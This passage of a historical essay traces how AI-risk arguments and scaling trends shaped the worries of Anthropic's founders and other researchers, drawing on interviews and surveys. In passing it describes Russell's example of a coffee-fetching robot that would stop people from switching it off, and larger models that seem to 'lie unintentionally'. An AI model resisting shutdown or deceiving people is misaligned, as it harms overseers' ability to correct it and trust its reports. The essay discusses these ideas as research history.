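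Olah's own research is on interpretability, which means working out what the parts inside a trained network are doing. Someone can study that in a small network without having an opinion about scale. But by the time of 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he thought it was necessary to work with the largest models. He had published on safety in 2016, so his interest in safety is documented earlier than his interest in large models. His case, like Brown's, gives little support to the view that scaling trends created the worry.

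### Clark's graphs

Clark came to the subject as a reporter. In 2014 he was making graphs of results on ImageNet, the image-recognition contest AlexNet had won, and trying to get stories about them published. People thought he was "completely mad", he says in the founders' film. In 2015 he wanted to write about NVIDIA, which makes graphics processors, because every AI paper had started to mention them, and Bloomberg thought that was mad too. In *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (The Transcript Desk, 2026), he recalls spending two years printing out research papers at his employer's expense and charting the field's progress.

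In 2016 he offered to become Bloomberg's full-time AI reporter if the company doubled his salary, knowing it would refuse. He thought about it overnight and resigned. Friends or colleagues wrote to tell him he was making the worst mistake of his life.

Of the six, Clark has the best claim to have discovered the trend for himself. He began the graphs before he met Amodei, whom he first tried to interview at a conference in 2015. He also read Amodei's Baidu papers at home, without needing a physicist friend to show him the results, and concluded that "something completely crazy is happening here".

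It is less clear whether he also discovered the danger for himself. The graphs date from the year *Superintelligence* came out, and a technology reporter covering AI through 2015 would almost certainly have heard the public warnings from Musk and others. He also wrote a story about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while he was still a journalist, so he had reported on the case for safety before he joined OpenAI.

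Clark's descriptions of the graphs are about how important AI would be. According to YesPress' *Jack Clark*, he called himself a technological pessimist who became an optimist through "repeated beatings over the head of scale" in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025). This remark can be read in two ways, and the curves did not frighten him on either reading. He may have meant that he used to doubt the technology would work and scale changed his forecast, or that he used to expect bad results from technology and scale made him more hopeful.

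One of Clark's memories comes closer to an example of worry that began with a model, in this case GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Clark was in an English airport, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles, when he messaged Amodei that it really worked and might have huge implications for policy. As Clark remembers it, Amodei replied, "Yes." People could see how a propagandist might use such a program without having read Yudkowsky. But Clark had by then spent more than two years at a laboratory with a safety team, so the subject wasn't new to him.

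### Why a safety team measured scaling

Scaling trends may have caused worry about AI, but at OpenAI worry about AI also led people to study scaling. In Anthropic's film, one founder says the scaling work took place within the safety team that Amodei had started, because the team thought forecasting AI trends would help get people to take safety seriously. The speaker is either Olah or Brown, since a machine-made transcript of the film labels both men with the same letter.

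This makes sense because some of Brown's advisers had dismissed AI safety on the grounds that they did not expect powerful AI, and Amodei had already tied the size of the risk to how far scaling alone could go. To judge how urgent its own work was, a team had to find out how far scaling alone could go. Sceptics who ignore philosophical arguments may also still consider measured trends.

In the film, Amodei gives a different reason for scaling the models up, which he calls the "whole reason". He wanted to train language models on human feedback, but the early ones weren't smart enough. The same method had taught a simulated robot to do backflips by having people compare two clips at a time. With language models, people compared two written replies. If the model can produce only muddled text, people are always choosing between two bad replies and have little chance of teaching it anything about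 honesty or kindness.

Kaplan adds that people at the time feared a powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with us. A language model has to learn much unstated human knowledge to predict what people write. Amodei had suggested this in 2013, and Yudkowsky had objected that a machine can understand what people value without caring about it. Training on human feedback was an attempt to make models care about those values as well. The plan for large language models was therefore partly a reply to the older argument, and that reply required scale.

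The founders already had this motive before they left OpenAI. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss human values with it.

But "whole reason" is too strong. Alec Radford had built OpenAI's first GPT model before Amodei's team joined the work, and Sutskever wanted to see how far transformers would go. Amodei had enlarged speech recognition networks at Baidu years before he had a safety team. Hestness and colleagues had published similar curves in 2017, with no purpose beyond better engineering. Concern about AI helps to explain why this team measured scaling at OpenAI in 2019, but others could have found the same laws without it, as Hestness and colleagues partly had.

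The measurements then encouraged larger models. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours that the early scaling work "somewhat led to GPT-3". The group's concern had therefore helped produce the data that contributed to GPT-3, which in turn gave them more to be concerned about. In the film, the founders recall that by 2020 they could see what was coming and felt they had to act together before it was too late.

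They also read the new results with the older arguments in mind. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei describes asking models to add two three-digit numbers. A model with five billion parameters always got the answer wrong, while one with a hundred billion got it right 70 or 80 percent of the time, even though the loss had fallen smoothly as the models grew. He thought this resembled the worry that AI might change very fast as it approached human level, and that it might offer a way to study such a change, though he wasn't sure the analogy was right. The takeoff debate had primed him to make this connection, since an engineer who had never heard of it would have seen only a surprising fact about arithmetic.

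Daniela Amodei described a second such result. A small model that doesn't know an answer tends to contradict itself when asked again, but some larger ones seemed to have learned "how to lie unintentionally". She said nobody thinks such a model intends to deceive. But the example supported the argument that some safety problems appear only in large models, so researchers have to build large models to study them.

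Her brother told the Future of Life Institute that the group's members had known one another for a long time, and had been aware of arguments about AI safety and worked on them over the years, always with an emphasis on experiment. He cautiously endorsed the full argument for a threat to humanity, which they had inherited, saying that it had many steps and seemed "at least potentially legitimate".

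### The charge that safety became a reason to accelerate

Critics in the AI safety community think the group's reasoning did harm. According to Hao, Amodei argued within OpenAI that it should scale its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that its lead would give it time to make them safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, when researchers generally considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to enlarge the models gradually.

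The critics object that a lead is useful for safety only if it lasts, and OpenAI showed its rivals what to do by publishing both the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind gave more resources to language models after GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research on OpenAI's safety side, had already moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo in favour of scaling language models. Human feedback also made the models pleasant enough to sell. On this view, people who sincerely feared AI sped up its development and got rather superficial safety measures in return.

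The group could answer that someone else would soon have done the same, since Baidu's scaling curves had been public since 2017 and computing power was getting cheaper for everybody. The critics point out that Google, which invented the transformer, did not fully commit until after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. That is decent evidence that OpenAI sped up the race, though it doesn't show by how much.

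The founders' main reply is the "race to the top", the argument that if a company can lead the industry and be safe, competitors will copy its precautions, as carmakers copied seat belts. They also argue that a company that refuses to build the technology can't show how to build it safely. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that large models are like infrastructure. He said they are blank and probably unaligned at first, and what matters is what a laboratory does with them afterwards.

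He also claims some success, saying in *Anthropic leadership conversation*, an annotated set of extracts from the film, that the three most prominent AI companies had a Responsible Scaling Policy within months of Anthropic's first. Clark adds that other laboratories "almost immediately" copied Anthropic's team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. A commenter who had worked on such tests disagreed. He recalled that the tests began across all three leading companies in the summer of 2022 and that, as far as he could tell, his own team had the idea.

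This reply is about what Anthropic did after 2021, but the charge is mostly about what its founders did in 2019 and 2020. It answers the charge only if safety research needed larger models then. Training on human feedback probably did need them, because GPT-1 had few abilities for it to build on. That is a stronger reason to build a somewhat larger model than to build the largest one possible and publish the results. Amodei and Christiano did discuss capping scale until researchers had solved certain safety problems, but that was in late 2022. They replaced the single cap with a series of thresholds, each requiring tests and stronger precautions, and the idea became the Responsible Scaling Policy.

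One founder in the group says in the film that he went to OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where he could focus on safety. He was reluctant to leave because he didn't know whether more AI laboratories would be good for the world, and he argued for a long time that the new organisation should be a nonprofit devoted to safety research.

Concern about AI could have led to the scaling research only if it was sincere, and the evidence suggests it was. Brown sought out safety work before he expected rapid progress, and Amodei gave his reason for wanting better language models while he was still at OpenAI. Many critics accept that the concern was real but object to what it led people to do. Their account gives the concern a larger role in the history of scaling than the founders' own account does, because it implies that GPT-3 would have come later without people who feared AI.

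## Researchers who saw the same trends and drew other conclusions

Most of the people who measured OpenAI's scaling laws already had a friend who worried about AI, so their histories can't show how the trends would have affected a researcher without such friends. Amodei's former colleagues at Baidu are a better test, because they produced the same smooth curves as he did in a laboratory whose head publicly dismissed such worries.

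### The rest of the Baidu team

*Deep Speech 2*, a speech recognition paper, has 34 authors, and Amodei is the only one who became well known for warning about AI. If seeing the scaling curves were enough to frighten people, more of the others should have become known for similar warnings. But fame is a crude measure of worry, because most engineers never say publicly whether they worry about extinction, and some of the other 33 may have worried privately.

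Greg Diamos worked on the 2015 paper and on the broader 2017 study that Joel Hestness led. He told Big Technology that scaling was "the most significant discovery I've seen in my life", so he took the trend at least as seriously as Amodei did. There is no known statement from Diamos or Hestness about whether the trend worried them or whether they had read Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Both stayed in the industry, Diamos as co-founder of a company that helps businesses adapt language models and Hestness at a maker of AI chips. Those choices are not good evidence that they were calm, because Amodei also went on to build more capable models.

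Amodei joined the team as an outsider. Diamos recalled that his colleagues didn't know what to do with a biologist's application, and that he urged them to hire Amodei after reading his code. Amodei had also debated Friendly AI with Yudkowsky a year earlier, which was unusual for a speech recognition engineer. People with different backgrounds thus responded differently in public to the same curves, as we would expect if the earlier argument mattered. But Amodei also had different friends and perhaps a different temperament, and he may well have talked about extinction over lunch while he was reading Altman's drafts. We can't use Diamos and Hestness to tell these explanations apart without knowing what they had read or heard.

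Andrew Ng, who ran the laboratory, is a clearer case. He believed in scale, and compared a large network to a rocket engine and data to its fuel. He had also heard the worry about AI by 2015, when he likened it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That objection is about timing, since Mars might become overcrowded one day. If timing had been his only objection, rapid progress should have weakened it, as it weakened Amodei's. Yet in 2023 Ng argued that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

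Ng therefore knew some version of both the argument for AI risk and the scaling trend, and remained unworried. His joke about Mars doesn't prove that he had studied the argument closely. If he had, then knowing both is not always enough to make a researcher worry.

### Radford, Sutton and LeCun

Alec Radford worked with Amodei's team on the models that followed his first GPT, so he almost certainly heard why his colleagues were worried. He has said very little in public about AI risk, and his own view is unknown.

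Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote perhaps the best-known defence of scaling, a short 2019 essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he argued that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for AI to take over from them and should not fear it.

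Like the risk writers, Sutton expects machines to become more capable than people and doubts that people will stay in charge. But he doesn't think this would be a disaster, a view close to the one the Singularity Institute's founders held in 2000. Scaling trends couldn't change his mind, because he disagrees with the risk writers about what would count as a good future.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, thinks the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). In a 2019 article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which evolution gave to some social animals and which engineers need not give to machines.

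Stuart Russell answered LeCun online with the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. If someone might switch the robot off and it can stop them, its best plan for fetching the coffee includes stopping them, even though it has no survival instinct. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it such a simple goal without safeguards.

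LeCun clearly understood the argument he rejected. Amodei had made much the same objection to Yudkowsky in 2013 but, unlike LeCun, later became more concerned.

Doubt that scaling is enough doesn't explain why LeCun is calmer about AI than Demis Hassabis. Big Technology reports that both think AI needs further breakthroughs to reach human level, yet Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

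### Four people who knew the argument and were less worried

In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, interviewed several researchers who expected people to solve AI safety without a special effort by those focused on the long-term future. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised four of these interviews, which were with himself, Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave, who also worked on AI safety. All four knew the argument for AI risk very well.

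Christiano said that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10 percent. He started out doubtful of any loss that large, because if many separate things each destroyed a tenth of the future's value, little would be left. He then listed ways the argument for catastrophe could fail. The problem might not exist, a little effort might fix it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems.

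A commenter objected that this reasoning shows which outcomes are worth planning for, not which are likely. Someone falling from a 90-storey building should plan as if there were a net below, because plans are useless otherwise, but she will probably die anyway. The objection seems right, so Christiano's 10 percent is not simply his probability of disaster.

Shah estimated around a 90 percent chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra efforts to prevent one. He expected problems to show up early in weaker systems and researchers to fix them, because nobody wants an AI that works against its makers. His estimate depended heavily on gradual progress. If AI instead advanced suddenly, he put the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent, though with much less confidence.

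Gleave gave about a 10 percent chance that the problem was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's position implies. He also gave only a 10 to 20 percent chance that AGI would come from small variations on existing techniques with far more data and computing power. He said he would raise that estimate if more spending on data and computation produced further milestones. By that test, he should have raised it when GPT-3 appeared the following year.

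Hanson was the least worried of the four. He thought human-level AI was probably centuries away, because the current boom looked to him like earlier ones that had come to little. He also argued that economists usually find limited losses from conflicting interests when one party hires another to act for it, even if the hired party is cleverer. Shah found this hard to believe for perfectly rational agents, and had looked for supporting papers but found few. Hanson still thought it worth having about a hundred people work on the problem.

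These interviews are good evidence that people can read the same argument and reach different conclusions. Hanson had debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 and still thought the danger remote. But the interviewees were optimists only by the standards of their field. Three of the four had chosen to work on AI safety, and a 10 percent risk of losing the future would alarm most people.

### Hinton's change of mind

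Hinton helped build AlexNet, the first major success of large networks, but he did not begin to warn the public strongly until May 2023, when he left Google. He said then that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

Hinton changed his forecast after comparing large language models with the brain, not because of scaling laws. A person has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and he thought the models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning than people do. Many copies of a model can also learn different things and immediately share them, which people can't do.

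Hinton had encountered the argument that AI could be dangerous years earlier. In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian, a reporter for the *New Yorker*, watched him talk with Bostrom at a meeting in London. Hinton said he did not expect AI before 2070 and feared that governments would use it to terrorise people. He told Bostrom that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control AI, Hinton answered that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

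So Hinton already accepted much of the danger in 2015 but thought it was far off. Eight years later he thought it was closer and became alarmed. This fits the explanation that people need both the argument and the trend better than most cases do, because a reporter recorded his earlier view at the time. However, his meeting with Bostrom doesn't show that he learned the argument from Bostrom. He could have thought of the comparison to a parent losing control of something cleverer on his own, as anyone who has raised children could.

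Hinton and Bengio began to warn about extinction from AI in 2023, but LeCun did not. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and they had watched the same models appear.

| Person | Expected scale to go far | Exposure to the risk arguments | Concern about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Diamos | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Joel Hestness | Yes, on the tasks he measured | Unknown | Unknown |
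| Andrew Ng | Yes | Had heard the worry by 2015; depth unknown | Low |
| Alec Radford | Probably | Almost certain, through colleagues | Unknown |
| Rich Sutton | Yes | By 2023; earlier exposure unknown | Low |
| Yann LeCun | No | By 2019 | Near zero |
| Demis Hassabis | Partly | Contact by 2011 | Enough to sign the 2023 statement |
| Robin Hanson | No | By 2008 | Low |
| Adam Gleave | Thought it unlikely in 2019 | By 2019 | Moderate |
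| Rohin Shah | Thought it possible in 2019 | By 2019 | Moderate |
| Geoffrey Hinton | By 2023 | By 2015 | High from 2023 |

No one in the table clearly came to worry about AI independently of earlier AI-risk writers. The table can't rule out that this happened, because Diamos and Hestness are the only two people who might not have encountered those writers' arguments, and we don't know whether either was worried. The table is evidence that exposure doesn't reliably produce worry, since LeCun and Hanson both knew the argument in detail and weren't worried.

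### How many AI researchers had met the argument

Surveys cover far more people than the table, but they rarely include questions about what respondents have read. The best-known series is from AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15 percent of those they reached responded, 2,778 people in all.

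The survey asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. The 1,113 who said "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median estimate of 9 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5 percent among the 621 who said "a little" or "very little". One table in the paper shows a much larger gap, with 71 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. That larger gap is probably a mistake, because the next table gives both groups a median of 5 percent for the same outcome.

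The smaller gap doesn't show that thinking about AI makes people worry, because, as Grace and colleagues point out, people who are already concerned have more reason to think about it. A person can also think hard about the subject without reading Bostrom.

Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median chance of extinction stayed at 5 percent, and the average chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent.

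These estimates didn't rise, which is weak evidence against the idea that seeing progress was enough to make researchers worry. It is weak because respondents were asked how likely a catastrophe was, not how soon it might come, and someone can become more anxious about an unchanged risk because it is closer. The 2023 round also drew on more venues, although respondents from the two original ones gave very similar answers.

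Grace and colleagues also showed some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. Of these respondents, 54 percent called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but most did not think it was more valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI. Many researchers evidently find the argument reasonable when they hear it but continue their work, much as Amodei did after 2013.

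Critics think the survey series encourages alarming answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who later regretted taking part, says the survey emphasises "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism. Open Philanthropy, one of the organisations that promoted concern about AI, also helped to measure that concern by paying for the 2023 round.

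In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They tried to avoid steering respondents, and asked in one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4 percent concerned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

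These results are compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about fake news. But the danger was a leading concern for the five researchers at the centre of this history, and O'Donovan and colleagues' question comes closer to measuring that. By their figures, people with that concern are a small minority of the field.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents to these surveys had therefore seen the trends without concluding, as Amodei and Sutskever did, that scaling would lead to AGI. This makes them an imperfect comparison group for testing how people respond to reaching that conclusion.

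Field did measure exposure, though in a much smaller survey of 111 people, mostly academics who had published on machine learning. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

| Idea | Knew it fairly well or well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
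| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, and accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But about 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, who tend both to know the terms and to worry about the risks, and they may account for much of the correlation.

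Another pair of results offers some support for the independent route. Although 63 percent of respondents hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Because these percentages add up to 114, at least 14 percent of respondents must have accepted the conclusion with little or no knowledge of the term. Some may have worked it out for themselves, and others may have picked it up from a film or a newspaper.

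Field also ran a small experiment in which each person read one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell on alignment and a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance.

Long conversations may influence researchers more than reading does. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and put the main arguments to them. When Gates's team followed up five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. These are self-reports, and the effect was not necessarily greater worry. Still, the result suggests that a day of arguing with Yudkowsky could influence someone like Amodei more than reading a few essays.

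Of the researchers Gates interviewed, 76 percent had already heard of AI safety in some form, and 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Estimates of exposure therefore range from about a fifth to three quarters, depending on whether one counts only people who know instrumental convergence well or everyone who has heard of AI safety. These estimates all cover the years after GPT-3, and nobody ran a comparable survey between 2008 and 2014, when Legg, Christiano and Amodei were forming their views.

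### What people working on long-term risks say influenced them

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed a different group, inviting people who worked on, or might work on, protecting humanity's long-term future. About 217 replied. AI was one of their main subjects but not the only one. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reports that 68 percent had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 61 percent had attended one of the world's top 15 universities.

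Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the influences respondents credited most for increasing the good they expected to do included 80,000 Hours, Bostrom's institute, local effective altruism groups, and the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20.

Open Philanthropy had looked for people these ideas had influenced, so its survey is weaker evidence that the risk writers created the worry than it may seem. It probably would not have invited a researcher who came to fear AI by watching networks improve and never joined the movement. The survey also mostly captured influences from 2015 to 2018, after Legg, Christiano and Amodei had encountered the argument.

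Rose's survey is more informative about how the influence worked. Respondents named the few things that had affected them most. Among the answers that fitted a category, organisations received about 40 percent of the credit, particular people about 30 percent, and books, blogs and other writing about 15 percent. Asking whether a researcher had read *Superintelligence* could therefore miss a large part of the influence. Sam McCandlish, for example, seems to have learned how serious AI was from a conversation with Amodei.

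### An invented example

In an invented example, five researchers watched networks improve and became worried about AI, and at least four of them had already encountered the risk argument. The example shows how much the answer depends on the people around those five.

If 30 percent of their peers had also met the argument, and exposure had nothing to do with worry, then each of the five had a 30 percent chance of having met it. The chance that at least four had done so is

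5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.03

The first term covers the five ways in which exactly four of them could have met the argument, and the second covers the case in which all five had. Chance would produce this result only 3 percent of the time, which is a good reason to suspect a link between exposure and worry. But if 80 percent of their peers had met the argument, the same sum gives about 74 percent, and the result would be unsurprising.

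The calculation also assumes that the researchers heard the argument independently of one another, which is false for people who share friends. Suppose three of the five belong to one circle, so that either all three have heard the argument or none has. Then at least four of the five have heard it only if the circle and at least one of the other two have. With a base rate of 30 percent, the chance of that is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 15 percent.

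| Share of peers who had met the argument | Chance if the five are independent | Chance if three share a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 2% |
| 30% | 3% | 15% |
| 50% | 19% | 38% |
| 80% | 74% | 77% |

At 30 percent, one shared circle makes the result five times as likely to happen by chance, so it is no longer very surprising. Worry can also spread between friends, so five worried friends may have made only one or two independent judgements between them.

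Friendship also makes it harder to choose the right base rate. In 2012, probably only a small share of machine learning researchers had encountered the argument. But Christiano and Karnofsky were both at the meeting about science that Amodei attended that December, and the share among the people there was probably far above 30 percent.

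## How far later accounts can be trusted

Many of the best-known statements about who influenced whom date from 2023 or later, when the speakers were recalling what they had read and discussed about a decade before. By then they ran famous companies or had spent years criticising those companies. Some had reasons to make Yudkowsky and effective altruism look important to the history of AI, and others to make them look marginal.

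### Credit for Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that "certainly he got many of us interested in AGI", that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded when few respectable people would discuss AGI, and that he was "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduced the post, took it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had more or less blamed Altman and his competitors for the coming end of the human race.

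Altman's post looks generous, but it was also a good way to embarrass a critic. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", so Altman was thanking him for something Yudkowsky considers a disaster. The post could still be true even if Altman wrote it to score a point, and the part about DeepMind is well supported, since Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010 and Thiel's firm then backed them. But Altman had no need to be exact, and he didn't say who he meant by "many of us".

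Some of Yudkowsky's sympathisers make much the same claim. One wrote in an online discussion that Yudkowsky's main achievement, by his own admission, was to interest a great many people in AI and help both companies come into existence, which by his own standards made matters far worse. Another replied that this was a clear win, because AGI might otherwise have come from finance or from a company with no interest in the danger. Though they disagreed about whether his influence was good, both thought it was large. Supporters of a small institute have some motive to believe this, since even a harmful influence would mean that the institute mattered.

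Yudkowsky tried to have such an influence. *anormative's quick takes*, by a forum user interested in the movement's history, quotes an email of 30 April 2003 in which Yudkowsky considered writing a book on rationality to attract the people the Singularity Institute needed. "Movements often start around books," he wrote, and "we don't have our book yet." The email is a contemporary record of his intentions, but it can't show that he influenced any particular researcher.

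anormative also warns that histories of ideas tend to arrange thinkers in a line, "as if they all read and are responding to those who came before them". Bostrom presented the idea of existential risk in 2001, some years after the philosopher Derek Parfit had written about the value of humanity's long future. He may have built on Parfit, or he may have got there through the technology enthusiasts on Yudkowsky's email lists. A neat line from Yudkowsky to Altman deserves the same suspicion.

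### Wanting AGI and fearing it

Altman credited Yudkowsky with making people want to build AGI, but did not write that Yudkowsky had made anyone afraid of it. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, notes that Yudkowsky himself began by wanting to speed up the "singularity", so someone who read him only in 2000 could have come away eager to build a superhuman machine and not worried about it.

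Hagey also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring a co-founder of DeepMind, presumably Legg. Yudkowsky plausibly influenced Legg's worry about the dangers of AI, because Legg discussed Yudkowsky's work in his thesis. He is less likely to have inspired Legg's ambition to build AI, since Legg says he became interested in the growth of computing power before the Institute was founded.

Amodei's best-known account of his career also concerns what drew him to AI. In an interview that Big Technology's podcast released on 30 July 2025, he presented his move to AI as a continuation of his work in biology (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). This explains why he went to Baidu, but not why he later wrote about AI accidents.

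He told the story while answering critics. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said, and he pointed to his father's death from an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The answer is powerful, and there is no reason to think it untrue. But when he explained the same career change in 2017, before he was famous enough to have to defend himself, he talked about his curiosity about how intelligence works. Both motives may be real, and which one he stressed probably depended on the occasion.

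Amodei also misremembered a small point in the same interview. He called "AGI" and "superintelligence" meaningless terms and said he had been consistent about this over the years: "in public, I never use those terms". But in his 2017 interview with Wiblin, he used "AGI" freely and preferred it to talking about superhuman AI. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone who now finds the risk writers' vocabulary embarrassing might similarly remember their arguments as less important to him than they were.

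### Anthropic's leaders on effective altruism

The accounts that give the earlier movement a smaller role come mostly from Anthropic, and they date from after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He was a prominent effective altruist and an early investor in Anthropic.

In a March 2025 WIRED article, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," and "I don't identify with that terminology." Her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

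Daniela Amodei had been more forthcoming in 2022, before FTX failed. In a Future of Life Institute interview quoted by Turing Post, she called her brother "a very early GiveWell fan, I think in 2007 or 2008". That is consistent with Dario's own 2010 guest post, which gives the year as 2008. Critics of the WIRED remarks also found the page for her 2017 wedding to Karnofsky, which described the couple as excited about effective altruism. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that her brother shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano.

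Askell's remark is also hard to reconcile with the record. When the article appeared, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had the power to choose some of the company's directors, included the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote online that the quotations were rather misleading in isolation. The same employee thought the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, though much less close than the movement's own organisations, which seems about right.

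Daniela Amodei later gave TIME a better description of her position, comparing it to that of people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways, but don't have a political affiliation". anormative called this a notable change from the WIRED interview. Others in the discussion thread thought that only the wording had improved, and one suggested that the company had dropped the earlier line because people laughed at it so much.

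Association with effective altruism became much more damaging in 2026. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, describe a memo that circulated in the White House that September. A political adviser to President Trump who does not work in the White House wrote in it that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named both Amodeis among the people who built the movement's network. This overstates Dario Amodei's role. The records from 2010 to 2017 show that he was an early donor and later advised one of the movement's funders, but not that he was a founder.

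*Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026), a British magazine essay with no sympathy for Trump, is also hostile to the company. It portrays Anthropic's leaders as a group whose belief in its own virtue has become cult-like. An author making that case has a reason to emphasize close ties and shared doctrine, while a company selling shares has a reason to play them down. d'Ancona puts Anthropic's value at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, in November 2026. Fortune had reported in October that the company's listing documents named Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors.

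The White House memo cannot have prompted what Daniela Amodei said in the WIRED article, because the memo appeared eighteen months later. FTX could have, and so could the ordinary caution of a large company talking to the press.

### Reasons to refuse the label

People can have honest reasons to avoid calling themselves effective altruists. In the forum discussion *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, one contributor gives the analogy of a New York Yankees fan who predicts that the team will win the World Series. Listeners discount that prediction more than they would if it came from someone who merely follows baseball. People who want a fair hearing for their views on AI may stay outside the movement for the same reason. Another contributor wanted some distance from the movement because of the racism and sympathy for authoritarian views they had seen there.

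The movement has also changed. A commenter under a post by Nanda, in *Neel Nanda's quick takes*, wrote that it had "gone from tuberculosis to transhumanism", which was not what the commenter had signed up for. Dario Amodei was choosing between tuberculosis treatment and vaccines when he wrote for GiveWell, so "outdated" might be a fair word for the version his family knew. (The commenter doubted that this was Anthropic's reason, since the company's leaders talk about AGI arriving within a few years.)

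Anthropic's founders have kept the movement's habit of giving money away, but not its name. All seven have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it was sad to see rich people in technology treat philanthropy as "inevitably fraudulent or useless". He evidently was not trying to hide his belief in philanthropy.

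Someone can give to GiveWell's charities or live with effective altruists without getting any opinion about AI from them. But Amodei recalls reading Yudkowsky several years before the movement had a name, so he had met the argument for AI risk early even if he never belonged to effective altruism in any sense. When he and Anthropic's other leaders reject the label, their answers are about membership and are very weak evidence of what he had read.

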